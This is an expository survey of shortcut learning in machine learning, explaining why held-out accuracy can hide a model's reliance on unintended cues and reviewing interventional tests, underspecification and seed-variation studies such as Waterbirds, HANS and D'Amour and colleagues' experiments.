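# Held-Out Accuracy, Shortcut Reliance and Interventional Tests on Frozen Models

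## What is a shortcut, and what does held-out accuracy measure?

Shortcut learning is a fault in which a machine-learning model gets right answers by relying on something that merely accompanies them. The fault is easy to miss because developers usually judge a model by its accuracy on examples held out from training, and a model with this fault can score very well on those examples. To find it, researchers change a chosen part of the input and compare the model's output before and after.

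Waterbirds, a dataset of bird pictures, is the field's standard example. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019) describe making it by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto backgrounds of water (an ocean or a lake) or land (a bamboo or broadleaf forest). Gulls, pelicans, mallards and other seabirds and waterfowl are labelled "waterbird", and all other species are labelled "landbird". In the training pictures, 95% of the waterbirds are on water and 95% of the landbirds are on land, while the remaining 5% of each have the opposite background. Researchers still use the dataset, for instance in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026).

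A predictor, or model, is a trained system that maps an input to an output, here a picture to one of the two labels. A cue is any property of the input that helps to predict the label. In these pictures, the shape of the bill and a lake behind the bird are both cues. The bird's appearance is the intended cue, because the people who set the task wanted a model that recognises birds. The background is a shortcut, which is an unintended cue that predicts the label in the available data but might not elsewhere. For example, a model that relies on the background could mislabel a mallard, which is a waterbird, when it is pictured in a forest.

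A model's reliance on a cue is how much its output changes when someone changes the cue and keeps the rest of the input the same. If a tester pastes the same mallard onto a lake and then onto a forest, and the model's label changes from "waterbird" to "landbird", the model relies on the background.

Which cue counts as intended depends on the task and can't be determined from the photographs alone. In *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, Steinmann, Divo and colleagues (2024) point out that someone might want to sort the same photographs by habitat. The background would then be the intended cue, and the bird would be the shortcut.

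### What the held-out test guarantees

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output, until its outputs match the labels on a set of examples. A model could do this by memorizing the examples, and it would then fail on new ones. To detect this, developers set aside a random part of the data before training and test the model on it afterwards. Held-out accuracy is the share of correct outputs on examples that come from the same distribution as the training data but were not used in training. Two sets of examples come from the same distribution if the same process produced and selected them, which a random split ensures.

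D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, describe the result of such a test as a guarantee about the model's aggregate performance on future data from the training distribution. Aggregate performance can be high even if the model fails on nearly every example of some rare kind, and the guarantee doesn't cover data from a different distribution.

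The counts for Waterbirds, which *SwordBench* (2026) lists, make this concrete.

| Bird | Background | Training pictures | Test pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird | Land | 3,498 | 2,255 |
| Landbird | Water | 184 | 2,255 |
| Waterbird | Water | 1,057 | 642 |
| Waterbird | Land | 56 | 642 |

A rule that ignores the bird and outputs "waterbird" for every water background and "landbird" for every land background is right on 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 of the 4,795 training pictures, or 95%. Its held-out accuracy would also be about 95% on any number of new pictures with the same mix of birds and backgrounds. On the test pictures, it is right on 2,897 of 5,794, or 50%, the same as random guessing.

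The test pictures are not a held-out set in the sense just defined, because Sagawa and colleagues deliberately balanced the backgrounds. A random sample of this size would have contained too few waterbirds on land to measure accuracy on them. When the paper reports average accuracy, it weights the four groups by their shares in the training data, which brings the background rule's accuracy back to 95%. Both figures for the rule are correct, each for a different population of pictures, but a developer who has only the usual random split will see only the 95%.

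A larger held-out set does not help here. With 1,000 pictures, the standard error of a 95% score is about 0.7 percentage points, and with 100,000 it is about 0.07. The estimate becomes more precise, but it is still an average over pictures in which the scenery nearly always matches the bird.

The held-out test does rule out memorisation. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, sort the rules that a model might follow into nested sets. Some possible rules fit the training data, some of those also succeed on held-out data, and only some of those are what people intended. High held-out accuracy shows that a model's rule succeeds on held-out data, but a developer needs a different kind of evidence to show that the rule is an intended one.

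Accuracy also depends on how common each label is. A model that labels every training picture "landbird" is right 77% of the time. Many studies therefore report AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a model scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For example, if a higher score means "more likely a waterbird", a model might score three waterbirds 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and two landbirds 0.6 and 0.2. The waterbird scores higher in five of the six possible waterbird-landbird pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. The model that labels everything "landbird" has an AUROC of 0.5, because all its scores are equal and a tie counts as half. The background rule, however, still has an AUROC of 0.95 on pictures in the training proportions, so using AUROC corrects for the mix of labels but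 not for reliance on the shortcut.

### A correlation in the data, reliance in a model

The background rule shows what a model could do with Waterbirds, not what any particular model does, and the literature has a separate term for each. The first, spurious correlation, refers to a property of data. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) give a formal condition for it in *UNMASK*: the probability of a label among examples with some attribute differs from its overall probability. In the Waterbirds training data, 23% of all pictures show a waterbird, but 85% of those with a water background do. This condition alone is too broad, because a pelican's bill also meets it. Steinmann and colleagues add that the attribute must be irrelevant to the task as people intend it.

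They also separate correlations that exist in the world from those introduced by data collection. Ducks live on water, so even a fair sample of duck photographs will show many lakes. But if a photographer's signature happens to appear only on the waterbird pictures, fairer sampling would remove the pattern. More and better data can therefore remove some spurious correlations but will reproduce others.

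One can find a spurious correlation by examining a dataset alone, but reliance is a property of a model, and a given model may not rely on that correlation. Ravuru and Srivastava found a case in MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which the task is to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Where the first sentence contains "always" or "every" and the second "never" or "no", the odds of a contradiction are ten times as high as elsewhere. Anyone who looked only at the data would consider this pattern a likely shortcut, yet neither of the two language models they examined, BERT and RoBERTa, met their criteria for reliance on it. Edits to three other patterns changed BERT's output but left RoBERTa's almost unchanged.

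Finding traces of a cue inside a model also doesn't show that the model relies on it. *Inference Dynamics* (2026), a study of visual cues in image classifiers, stresses that researchers may be able to read a cue accurately from a network's late layers even when the cue has no effect on the output.

*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) puts reliance into a formula. Write $h$ for the model's output and $y$ for the correct value. Write $\bar{h}$ for the output averaged over the values of the shortcut while the intended cue stays the same. The mean squared error then splits in two:

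$$\mathbb{E}[(h-y)^2] = \mathbb{E}[(\bar{h}-y)^2] + \mathbb{E}[(h-\bar{h})^2]$$

The last term is the variation in the output that the shortcut causes. Under the paper's definition, a model relies on the shortcut whenever this term exceeds zero. The split holds only if the shortcut adds no information about $y$ once the intended cue is known. Real features often meet this condition only in part, as the paper notes.

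A toy model scores each picture by adding 0.6 for a waterbird and 0.4 for a water background, and outputs "waterbird" when the total exceeds 0.5. A waterbird scores 1 on water and 0.6 on land, and a landbird scores 0.4 on water and 0 on land, so the model labels every picture correctly. Let $y$ be 1 for waterbirds and 0 for landbirds, and let half of each kind sit on each background. The average score is then 0.8 for waterbirds and 0.2 for landbirds. Each average is 0.2 away from the correct $y$, which contributes 0.2² = 0.04 to the mean squared error. The background moves each score 0.2 above or below its average, which adds another 0.04, for a total of 0.08.

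On pictures in the 95-to-5 proportions of the Waterbirds training data, the same model's total error falls to 0.008, because the unusual pairings are rare. Swapping the background still moves its score by 0.4. Reliance therefore comes in degrees and need not produce a single wrong label. Someone who waits for the background to vary on its own will see very little variation.

### Observing and intervening

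Observing here means measuring how the cue occurs together with the label or the model's output in the pictures as given, while intervening means setting the cue ourselves.

Observing a model's outputs can convincingly suggest that it uses the background when it doesn't. Suppose a model recognises every bird perfectly and ignores the background. On the Waterbirds training pictures, it still outputs "waterbird" for 85% of the water backgrounds and less than 2% of the land backgrounds, because waterbirds are mostly pictured on water. Anybody who tabulated these outputs would wrongly conclude that the model probably uses the background.

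An intervention separates the two explanations. The tester keeps the bird in each picture and replaces the background. The perfect bird-recogniser always gives the same label as before, while the background rule always changes its label. The swap works because the tester now chooses the background, which in the collected pictures depended largely on the kind of bird. D'Amour and colleagues call tests of this form contrastive evaluations, meaning that they modify a single input and compare the outputs within the matched set.

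Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy among subgroups defined by label and shortcut value, such as waterbirds on land and waterbirds on water. Comparing these subgroups is an observational way to look for shortcut reliance. In ordinary photographs, however, a gull inland and a gull at sea may differ in light, distance and posture as well as scenery, and any of these differences could cause a gap in accuracy between the groups.

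A frozen model is a trained model whose parameters do not change during testing. If its software adds no random noise, the same input always gives the same output, so any difference between two outputs must come from the difference between the two inputs. A tester can therefore run two versions of one picture through the model and compare the outputs directly. Most experimental sciences lack this option; a doctor, for example, cannot both give a patient a drug and withhold it at the same time, and has to compare groups of people instead. *ISAAC* (2026) makes direct comparisons with models that predict whether a drug binds to a protein, keeping the drug fixed and changing only the protein's sequence. Retraining between the two runs would spoil the comparison, because one training procedure can produce models that have equal held-out accuracy but behave differently elsewhere, which D'Amour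 and colleagues call underspecification.

### Where the names come from

The idea is much older than machine learning. In Berlin in the early 1900s, a horse called Hans tapped out the answers to sums with a hoof, apparently to the satisfaction of a commission of experts. In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst describes how he and his colleagues tested the horse. When they showed Hans a written number, 98% of his answers were right if the questioner also knew the number, but only 8% if the questioner did not. The corresponding results for sums were 29 out of 31 and 3 out of 31.

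Pfungst then watched the questioners closely and noticed that they bent forward slightly after asking and, without meaning to, jerked their heads up once the horse had tapped the right number. He tested this by giving the signals himself, so that, in his words, "artificial synthesis became the test of the correctness of analytical observation". He asked for the sum of 3 and 4 but stayed bent over until the count reached 14, and the horse tapped 14 times.

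Psychologists later adopted the term "Clever Hans phenomenon", and Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, applied it to image classifiers and game-playing programs. In their best-known case, a classifier recognised horse pictures largely by a source tag that appeared in a corner of about a fifth of them.

By 2020, several research communities were working on much the same problem under names such as dataset bias, covariate shift and the Clever Hans effect. That year Geirhos and colleagues grouped this work under the name shortcut learning, which stuck. Usage still varies a little. Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under harder conditions. Steinmann and colleagues speak of a shortcut only once a model uses a spurious correlation. Calling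 the cue itself the shortcut, and a model's use of it "reliance", lets us say that a dataset contains a shortcut before anyone has trained a model on it.

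## Why can equal accuracy hide reliance on different cues?

A model's accuracy is an average over the inputs that occur in the data, weighted by how often each one occurs. If $p(x)$ is the probability of input $x$, $f(x)$ is the model's output and $Y$ is the correct label, then

$$\text{accuracy}(f) = \sum_x p(x)\,P(Y = f(x) \mid x)$$

An input that never occurs has $p(x) = 0$, so the model's output on it does not affect accuracy. Rare inputs have only a small effect. For example, a model that mislabels every waterbird on land in the Waterbirds training pictures loses just over one percentage point of accuracy.

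Models can also have equal accuracy while disagreeing on common inputs, provided that their errors balance.

### Two cues that are right equally often

Suppose a fair coin flip decides each label, heads or tails, and each input consists of two cues, the intended cue C and the shortcut S. Each cue matches the label 90% of the time, and their errors are independent given the label. One model, the C-copier, always outputs the value of C, and another, the S-copier, always outputs the value of S.

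| Cue C | Cue S | Share of inputs | C-copier | S-copier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 81% | Right | Right |
| Right | Wrong | 9% | Right | Wrong |
| Wrong | Right | 9% | Wrong | Right |
| Wrong | Wrong | 1% | Wrong | Wrong |

Both copiers are right on the same 81% of inputs. They give different outputs on another 18%, and each is right on half of those, so each has an accuracy of 81% + 9% = 90%.

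No model can do better than 90% here. The cues agree on 82% of examples, and the label matches them in 81 out of 82 of those cases, so the best output is the value they share. On the other 18%, the label is equally likely to match either cue, so any choice is right half the time. The maximum accuracy is therefore 81% plus half of 18%. Every rule that outputs the shared value when the cues agree reaches this maximum, whether it follows C, follows S or picks at random when they disagree. A developer who keeps the most accurate model has no reason to prefer one of these rules to another.

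Now a tester inverts S in every input and leaves C unchanged. The C-copier is still right 90% of the time. The S-copier falls to 10%, and the rule that picks at random when the cues disagree falls to 50%.

AUROC distinguishes these models slightly better than accuracy does. A model that scores each input by how many of the two cues show heads has an AUROC of 0.972, while each copier has 0.90. A low AUROC can therefore be a sign that a model leaves out a useful cue, but it does not identify which one. Choosing models by AUROC would not favour the intended cue either, since the model with 0.972 relies on S as heavily as on C.

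### When conflict cases are rare or absent

A conflict case is an input on which the intended cue and the shortcut point to different labels. In the example above, 18% of inputs are conflict cases. Suppose instead that C is always right and S matches the label with probability $r$. The C-copier then scores 100% and the S-copier scores $r$, so the gap is $1 - r$.

A held-out set of 500 examples contains about 25 conflict cases at $r = 0.95$ and about five at $r = 0.99$. At $r = 0.999$, it has a 61% chance of containing none. At $r = 1$, a set of any size contains none.

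Five errors in 500 would stand out if the C-copier made none. But real models also make mistakes for other reasons, such as blurred pictures and wrong labels. At around 95% accuracy, a score on 500 examples has a standard error of about one percentage point, which is as large as the gap between the two models at $r = 0.99$.

The same reasoning gives a bound for any two models $f$ and $g$ that agree wherever the cues agree:

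$$|\text{accuracy}(f) - \text{accuracy}(g)| \;\le\; P(f \neq g) \;\le\; P(\text{conflict case})$$

Inputs on which the two models give the same output add equally to both accuracies. Any gap in accuracy must therefore come from inputs on which their outputs differ, and by assumption these are all conflict cases. When C is perfect, the gap is as large as the bound allows. In the example with two 90% cues, the bound is 18 points but the gap is zero, because both models make the same number of errors on the conflict cases.

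*Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) bounds how often two models of similar accuracy can disagree. When there are two labels, one model must be wrong wherever they disagree. So if the more accurate model has error rate $e$ and the other's error rate is at most $\epsilon$ higher, they disagree on at most $2e + \epsilon$ of the data. Two models with 90% accuracy can disagree on up to 20% of inputs. The C-copier and S-copier disagree on 18%, which is below the limit only because they are both wrong on some inputs.

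The paper also builds a dataset of 100 points on which four simple classifiers are each 75% accurate, the best possible for their type, but any two of them disagree on 50 points. On real reoffending records, a model one percentage point less accurate than the best one gave a different prediction for over 17% of people.

The bound of Marx and colleagues tightens as accuracy rises, and at 100% it rules out disagreement, but only on inputs that occur in the data. When $r = 1$, the C-copier and the S-copier both score 100% and agree on every example a developer has, but they would disagree on every conflict case that someone made by hand.

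*Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (Scimeca, Oh and colleagues, 2021) uses training pictures of simple objects whose colour, shape and size are made to vary together, so that any one of them predicts the label perfectly. With three values for each property, there are 27 possible combinations, but the training data contain only three. Held-out data from the same source contain the same three, so accuracy on them does not test a model's output on the other 24. A model could label those 24 combinations in any of $3^{24}$, or about 282 billion, ways and still get a perfect score.

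Scimeca and colleagues test which cue a model uses by showing it an object whose cues point to different labels. If small objects went with label 1 in training, triangles with label 2 and blue objects with label 3, the label the model gives a small blue triangle indicates which cue it used. Their networks mostly relied on colour.

### Can the data reveal which cue is spurious?

In the examples so far, C is the intended cue by stipulation. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) gives a short proof that no statistical analysis of the data can identify the intended cue without further information. This includes looking for the cue that predicts the label more reliably.

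A model that relies on the shortcut gets an input wrong when the two cues conflict and the intended cue is right. If C is the intended cue, these inputs are (C heads, S tails) with the label heads and (C tails, S heads) with the label tails. If S is the intended cue, they are the same two inputs with the labels exchanged. Swapping the names "intended cue" and "shortcut" therefore reverses the right answer on every one of these inputs without changing anything in the dataset.

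A classifier gives one output for each input, so in each conflict case it is right under exactly one of the two namings. Its accuracies on the conflict group under the first and swapped namings therefore add up to 100%, and at least one of them is always 50% or lower. The C-copier gets 100% and 0%, the S-copier gets 0% and 100%, and a classifier that gets 70% under one naming gets 30% under the other. The proof assumes that both kinds of conflict case are equally common, but the two cues need not be equally reliable.

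Alavi describes this result as folklore and credits an earlier version to Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, who show that the less reliable cue can be the one worth using. In their example, cue 1 matches the label 75% of the time and cue 2 matches it 85% of the time. The data come from two batches of equal size, which someone has mixed together. Two different processes could have produced them:

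- Cue 1 determines the label, except for a random 25% of cases. Cue 2 then copies the label, 80% of the time in one batch and 90% in the other.
- Cue 2 determines the label, except for a random 15% of cases. Cue 1 then copies the label, 80% of the time in one batch and 70% in the other.

Both processes yield the same mixture. For instance, both cues are right in 63.75% of examples and both are wrong in 3.75%. But if the copying cue behaves differently in a third batch, a model that follows cue 2 will fail under the first process and keep working under the second.

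Lin and colleagues tried this with pictures of the handwritten digits 0 and 1 in red or green. In the shape task, the digit's shape is cue 1 in the first process. In the colour task, the pictures follow the second process, so colour determines the label. In each test set, the copying cue matches the label only 10% of the time.

| Training method | Uses batch labels? | Shape task: training accuracy | Shape task: test accuracy | Colour task: training accuracy | Colour task: test accuracy |
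|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 86.4% | 14.5% | 86.3% | 80.1% |
| EIIL | No | 72.5% | 67.2% | 74.0% | 17.8% |
| IRM | Yes | 71.4% | 66.4% | 84.9% | 84.7% |

Ordinary training apparently produced a model that follows colour in both tasks, with nearly identical training accuracy. Following colour failed badly in the shape task but worked fine in the other. EIIL, a method that tries to guess the batches and then looks for a cue that is stable across them, had the opposite results. Judged on the shape task alone, it would have looked like a solution, but it worked there because its built-in assumptions happened to suit the task.

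IRM, which receives the true batch labels, did reasonably well on both tasks. In the shape task, the batch labels show that the link between shape and label is the same in both batches, while the link between colour and label varies. In the colour task, the link with colour is the same and the link with shape varies. The batch labels come from outside the mixed data, and using them also requires assuming that the stable cue is the one people want, which is often sensible but isn't a finding from the data.

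Statisticians call a quantity identifiable, under given assumptions, if any two models of the world that satisfy the assumptions and produce the same data give it the same value. *The Dark Matter of Clinical Data* (2026) applies this definition to hospital records and notes that one pair of models that produce the same data but give different values is enough to refute identifiability. Lin and colleagues' two processes are such a pair. Collecting more examples from the same mixture won't help, because the whole distribution is the same under both processes.

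### What people mean by "spurious"

In statistics, a correlation between two things is spurious if neither causes the other, as when a third thing causes both. Many correlations that are spurious by this definition are still useful. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) gives the example of the tides and the brightness of the night. The moon causes both, but a model that predicts the tides from the brightness of the night might do fairly well.

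Machine-learning researchers seldom use the causal definition. Bell and Wang surveyed 287 papers on the subject and found it in only 12. Far more papers described a correlation as a problem because it would not hold on new data (44%), because it was irrelevant to the task (36%), because using it could cause harm (28%) or because a person would not use it (18%). Some papers gave more than one of these reasons.

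Each of these reasons depends on something that the training data do not contain. The most common reason, that a correlation will not hold on new data, requires specifying which new data. Bell and Wang observe that no correlation could hold in every possible dataset, because a dataset can be constructed to break it. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* makes this dependence explicit by defining a spurious feature through two distributions. The feature provides information about the correct value beyond what the intended cue provides during training, but no additional information once the model is in use. To apply this definition, one has to know or guess the conditions in which people will use the model.

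Whether a cue is irrelevant depends on what the task is. The background in the Waterbirds pictures, for example, would be relevant to someone sorting them by habitat. In *Predicting is not Understanding*, Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) use the term "underspecification gap" for the difference between the information in a dataset and the information needed to perform a task as desired.

Automated searches for spurious features have the same requirement. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) study which stories, jokes, papers and other works people prefer. They count a feature as spurious if it predicts those preferences without capturing the quality they want to measure. Some of their checks are statistical. They might find, for instance, that first-person stories get more votes only because horror prompts attract both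 first-person narration and votes. But their procedure ends by asking a language model whether a feature reflects the quality of the work or only the circumstances in which it was collected, and answering that requires a judgement about what "quality" means.

### Structural mismatch and underspecification

Training may return a model that relies on the shortcut even when everyone agrees on the intended cue. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish two causes. In a structural mismatch, the most accurate model for the training distribution has to use the shortcut. In underspecification, some equally accurate models use the shortcut and others don't, and accuracy doesn't determine which one training returns.

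Their example of a structural mismatch is a classifier of skin lesions that relied heavily on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around lesions they judged to be cancerous. The doctors may have known things that the photograph doesn't show. If so, the ink adds information, and a model that doesn't use it will score lower on held-out photographs. But the model is meant to help with diagnosis, before any doctor has marked the lesion.

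The two-cue example becomes a structural mismatch if S matches the label 95% of the time and C still matches it 90% of the time. The S-copier is then the most accurate model possible, and the C-copier is five percentage points less accurate. *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model* (2026) proves that in a setting of this kind the shortcut rule has the lower training error exactly when the shortcut is, on average, more reliable in the training data than the intended cue. More data makes selecting the shortcut more certain. Under the paper's bound, a developer who keeps whichever copier makes fewer errors on a random training sample will choose the S-copier at least 71% of the time with 1,000 examples and at least 99.8% with 5,000.

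Whether a model needs the shortcut can depend on how it is scored. With two 90% cues, a model that uses C gains no accuracy by also using S. But most training methods also reward a model for being confident when it is right. When C and S agree, the odds that they are right are 81 to 1, compared with 9 to 1 for C alone, so a model that uses both cues can justifiably be more confident. Alavi's analysis implies that logistic regression, a standard method that fits probabilities, would give the two cues equal influence here. The resulting model would rely on the shortcut, even though a model that ignored it would be just as accurate.

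Underspecification is purest when $r = 1$, so that both cues are always right. Relying on C would then not lower accuracy, yet the model may not use it. Alavi derives the result for a simple linear model, which multiplies each cue by a weight and adds the products. If training by the usual method of small corrective steps runs long enough, each cue's influence on the output is proportional to the square of the number that encodes it. If the data record C as ±1 and S as ±2, S has four times the influence of C, and the model follows S in every conflict case. Recording S in units four times as large, as ±0.5, would instead produce a model that follows C. Both models score 100% on held-out data.

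D'Amour and colleagues give a similar example from epidemiology, in a model with two unknowns: the rate $\beta$ at which an infected person infects others and the average duration $D$ of an infection. Early in an epidemic, case numbers grow at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, so the early data determine only that difference. An infection that lasts one day with $\beta = 1.3$ per day and an infection that lasts 20 days with $\beta = 0.35$ both grow at 0.3 per day. In the model, about 3% of the population is infected at the peak of the one-day infection and about 58% at the peak of the 20-day infection. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted the model to simulated early data, the forecast depended on the starting value of $D$ in the fitting procedure. Epidemiologists deal with this by using other evidence, such as how long patients carry the virus.

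If a developer trains the same kind of model repeatedly and changes only arbitrary details, such as the random starting values, a structural mismatch should produce much the same defect each time. Underspecification can instead produce models with equal held-out accuracy but different defects. D'Amour and colleagues found this pattern in deep networks for several applications.

The two problems also need different remedies. In a structural mismatch, removing the shortcut lowers the score on data like the training data, so a developer who selects models by that score will keep choosing ones that use the shortcut. Under underspecification, a model can use the intended cue without losing accuracy, and the difficulty is recognising which model does.

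### What accuracy can rule out

None of this makes accuracy useless as evidence about cues. *The Dark Matter of Clinical Data* distinguishes hypotheses that data can refute from hypotheses that data can confirm, and claims about a model's cues are often of a kind that a score can refute. If a shortcut alone can achieve at most $r$, a model with accuracy $A$ greater than $r$ must be using something else. It must also get some conflict cases right. Even if it is right on every other input, its accuracy on the conflict cases must be at least

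$$\frac{A - r}{1 - r}$$

On pictures in the Waterbirds training proportions, the background rule achieves 95% accuracy, so a model that achieves 98% is right on at least 60% of the conflict cases. This is informative, but limited in two ways. First, a model can rely partly on the background without ever being wrong, like the one in the previous section that added up points for bird and background. Second, the 60% is an average over two kinds of conflict case. Of the 240 conflict cases in the training pictures, 184 are landbirds on water, so a model could be right on 144 of those, mislabel every waterbird on land and still reach 98%.

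Accuracy can also show that a model uses an unintended cue, if it is higher than the intended cue alone would allow. In Lin and colleagues' shape task, shape predicts the label only 75% of the time, so the 86.4% accuracy from ordinary training could not have come from shape alone.

*What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (Verma, 2026) examines this problem in a popular collection of real and fake news articles. Published classifiers often exceed 99% accuracy on it, although deciding whether a claim is true generally requires evidence from outside the article. All 21,417 real articles come from Reuters, and the 23,481 fake ones come from other outlets. The name "Reuters" appears in 99.21% of the real articles and 0.04% of the fake ones, so a rule that looks only for that name is right about 99.6% of the time. A classifier given only each article's subject category, and none of its text, makes no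 errors. Because these shortcuts work so well, no score on the collection could show that a model assesses truth.

It is easy to measure how well a shortcut alone predicts the label, and Verma recommends that anyone who uses this collection do so. But this test covers only the shortcuts that somebody has thought of. When Verma removed the subject categories, the agency's name and thousands of duplicate articles, the F1 score of a simple word-based classifier (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, with a maximum of 1) fell only from 0.9935 to 0.9814. After Verma also deleted the 1,000 most influential words, the score was still 0.926. Verma attributes most of the remaining performance to differences in editorial style, which are spread too thinly across the text to be removed as a single item.

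## How much do trained models of equal accuracy differ?

Even if equally accurate models can rely on different cues, ordinary training might produce the same sort of model every time. To test this, researchers train one kind of model repeatedly on the same data, changing only the random seed, a number that determines arbitrary details of training such as the parameters' starting values and the order of the examples. They check that the models have similar accuracy on held-out data, then compare them on other inputs, preferably conflict cases.

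Two papers established that trained models of equal accuracy can differ a great deal. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) studied a language task. A year later, D'Amour and colleagues used photographs, text and medical data.

### One hundred fine-tunings of BERT

McCoy and colleagues took one copy of BERT, already trained on a large body of text, and fine-tuned it (trained it further) 100 separate times on MNLI, the collection of sentence pairs labelled "follows", "contradicts" or "neither". The runs differed only in the order of the examples and the starting values of the small classifier that converts BERT's output into a label.

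All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on 9,815 held-out sentence pairs. On average, two models disagreed on 6.9% of the pairs, whereas the bound from Marx and colleagues allows models with these error rates to disagree on up to about 32%. The 100 models therefore look nearly interchangeable on held-out data.

In MNLI, a second sentence that reuses the words of the first usually follows from it. A model can exploit this by checking for shared words and ignoring the grammar. HANS, a test set that McCoy and Linzen had built with Ellie Pavlick, consists of pairs in which every word of the second sentence also appears in the first. In 15 of its 30 sentence constructions, the second sentence follows from the first. The other 15 are conflict cases, in which the word overlap suggests that it follows but the grammar shows that it doesn't. HANS counts "contradicts" and "neither" as one answer,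 so random guessing gets 50%.

Where overlap gives the right answer, every model scored at least 93% in each of the test's three main categories. The results on conflict cases were very different, as these eight constructions show.

| Construction | Example (the second sentence does not follow) | Lowest | Highest | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | The doctor visited the lawyer. / The lawyer visited the doctor. | 0% | 66% | 19% | 17 points |
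| Prepositional phrase | The tourist by the manager saw the artists. / The artists saw the manager. | 4% | 76% | 41% | 18 points |
| Relative clause | The actors saw the author who the judge advised. / The author saw the judge. | 9% | 67% | 33% | 14 points |
| Conjunction | The doctors saw the athlete and the judge. / The athlete saw the judge. | 12% | 72% | 45% | 15 points |
| Passive | The student was stopped by the doctor. / The student stopped the doctor. | 0% | 4% | 1% | 1 point |
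| Clause after "unless" or similar | Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor. / The senators ran. | 14% | 70% | 41% | 12 points |
| Clause after a verb such as "said" | The tourists said that the lawyer saw the banker. / The lawyer saw the banker. | 2% | 42% | 17% | 8 points |
| Phrase attached to the subject | The managers near the scientist shouted. / The scientist shouted. | 0% | 35% | 12% | 7 points |

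Two models trained on the same examples had almost the same score on MNLI, but one got every swapped pair wrong and the other got two-thirds of them right.

The passives show the opposite pattern, with no model getting more than 4% of them right. On at least four other constructions, no model exceeded about 5%. All 100 models relied on word overlap to some extent, and the seed changed how much they did so in only some constructions. A defect that every run shares could come from a structural mismatch or from the pretrained copy of BERT, which was the same in every run. McCoy and colleagues suspected that repeating the pretraining as well would increase the variation.

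D'Amour and colleagues pretrained a larger version of BERT five times with different seeds and fine-tuned each copy on MNLI 20 times. Accuracy on MNLI stayed between 83.4% and 84.4%, while accuracy on HANS depended on both the pretraining and fine-tuning seeds. The rank correlation between the two accuracies was 0.07, so picking the model with the best MNLI score would hardly have helped to find one that ignores word overlap.

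### Photographs, pronouns and genetic scores

In the same paper, D'Amour and colleagues tested whether the pattern extends beyond sentence pairs by training 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Their mean accuracy on the ordinary test photographs was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, the mean fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. The standard deviation rose less for brightened photographs, to 0.3 points. These results show that the networks process pictures differently, but they don't identify the cues responsible.

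The pronoun experiment comes closer to measuring reliance on a particular shortcut. The model must work out whom a pronoun refers to, as in "The mechanic phoned the customer because she had finished the repair." The meaning determines the answer, but a model may also use the fact that most mechanics are men. The researchers changed only the pronoun's gender and recorded how much the model's probability for the profession changed. They correlated these changes with the percentage of women in each profession in the United States.

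Their 100 models, again from five pretrainings with 20 fine-tunings each, scored between 96.0% and 96.5% on the ordinary pronoun test. The correlation with the employment figures ran from 0.26 to 0.51. Earlier work on models of quite different types had found correlations from 0.31 to 0.55, so changing the seed mattered about as much as changing the type of model. A correlation describes the pattern of the changes but not their size, so a model whose probabilities barely move could still have a high correlation.

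The genetic example uses a polygenic risk score rather than a neural network. The score adds up the effects of many genetic variants to predict a trait, in this case the pressure inside the eye. Neighbouring variants often occur together, so researchers group them and include one representative of each group in the score. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 scores with different representatives, using data from mostly British participants in the UK Biobank, a large health study. The scores performed similarly on other British participants but varied much more on participants whom the paper labels "non-British". The rank correlation between a score's performance in the two groups was only 0.135.

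### Separating real differences from sampling noise

A difference between two test scores can also be due to chance in which examples the test contains. This matters because the unusual test sets in these studies are often small.

ImageNet's ordinary test has 50,000 photographs. If all the networks had the same underlying accuracy of 19.7% on pixelated versions of these photographs, and their errors were independent, a rough calculation gives a standard deviation of about 0.18 percentage points in their measured accuracies from chance alone. The observed standard deviation is 13 times as large.

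D'Amour and colleagues used several other checks where the answer was less obvious:

- For ObjectNet, a set of photographs that show familiar objects in unusual settings and positions, they compared the spread of the 50 accuracies with the spread they would get if the errors fell on the networks at random. A spread as large as the observed one would be rare (p = 0.002). On the ordinary test photographs, it would be unremarkable (p = 0.203).
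- They trained ten models to detect eye disease in retinal photographs and tested them on a type of camera absent from the training data. They had only 287 such photographs, compared with 3,712 in the ordinary test, so they estimated the uncertainty in each standard deviation before comparing the two. The larger spread on the new camera was unlikely to be an accident (p = 0.007).
- For ten models that classify skin conditions, they shuffled the skin-type labels among the test pictures and recalculated the spread within each type. The variation on one skin type remained hard to explain by chance (p = 0.03). On another, which had also looked unusually variable, chance was a sufficient explanation (p = 0.29).
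- In the pronoun experiment, they compared the variation between models from different pretrainings with the variation among models from the same pretraining. The ratio would be near 1 if the pretraining seed had no effect, and it was 7.9.

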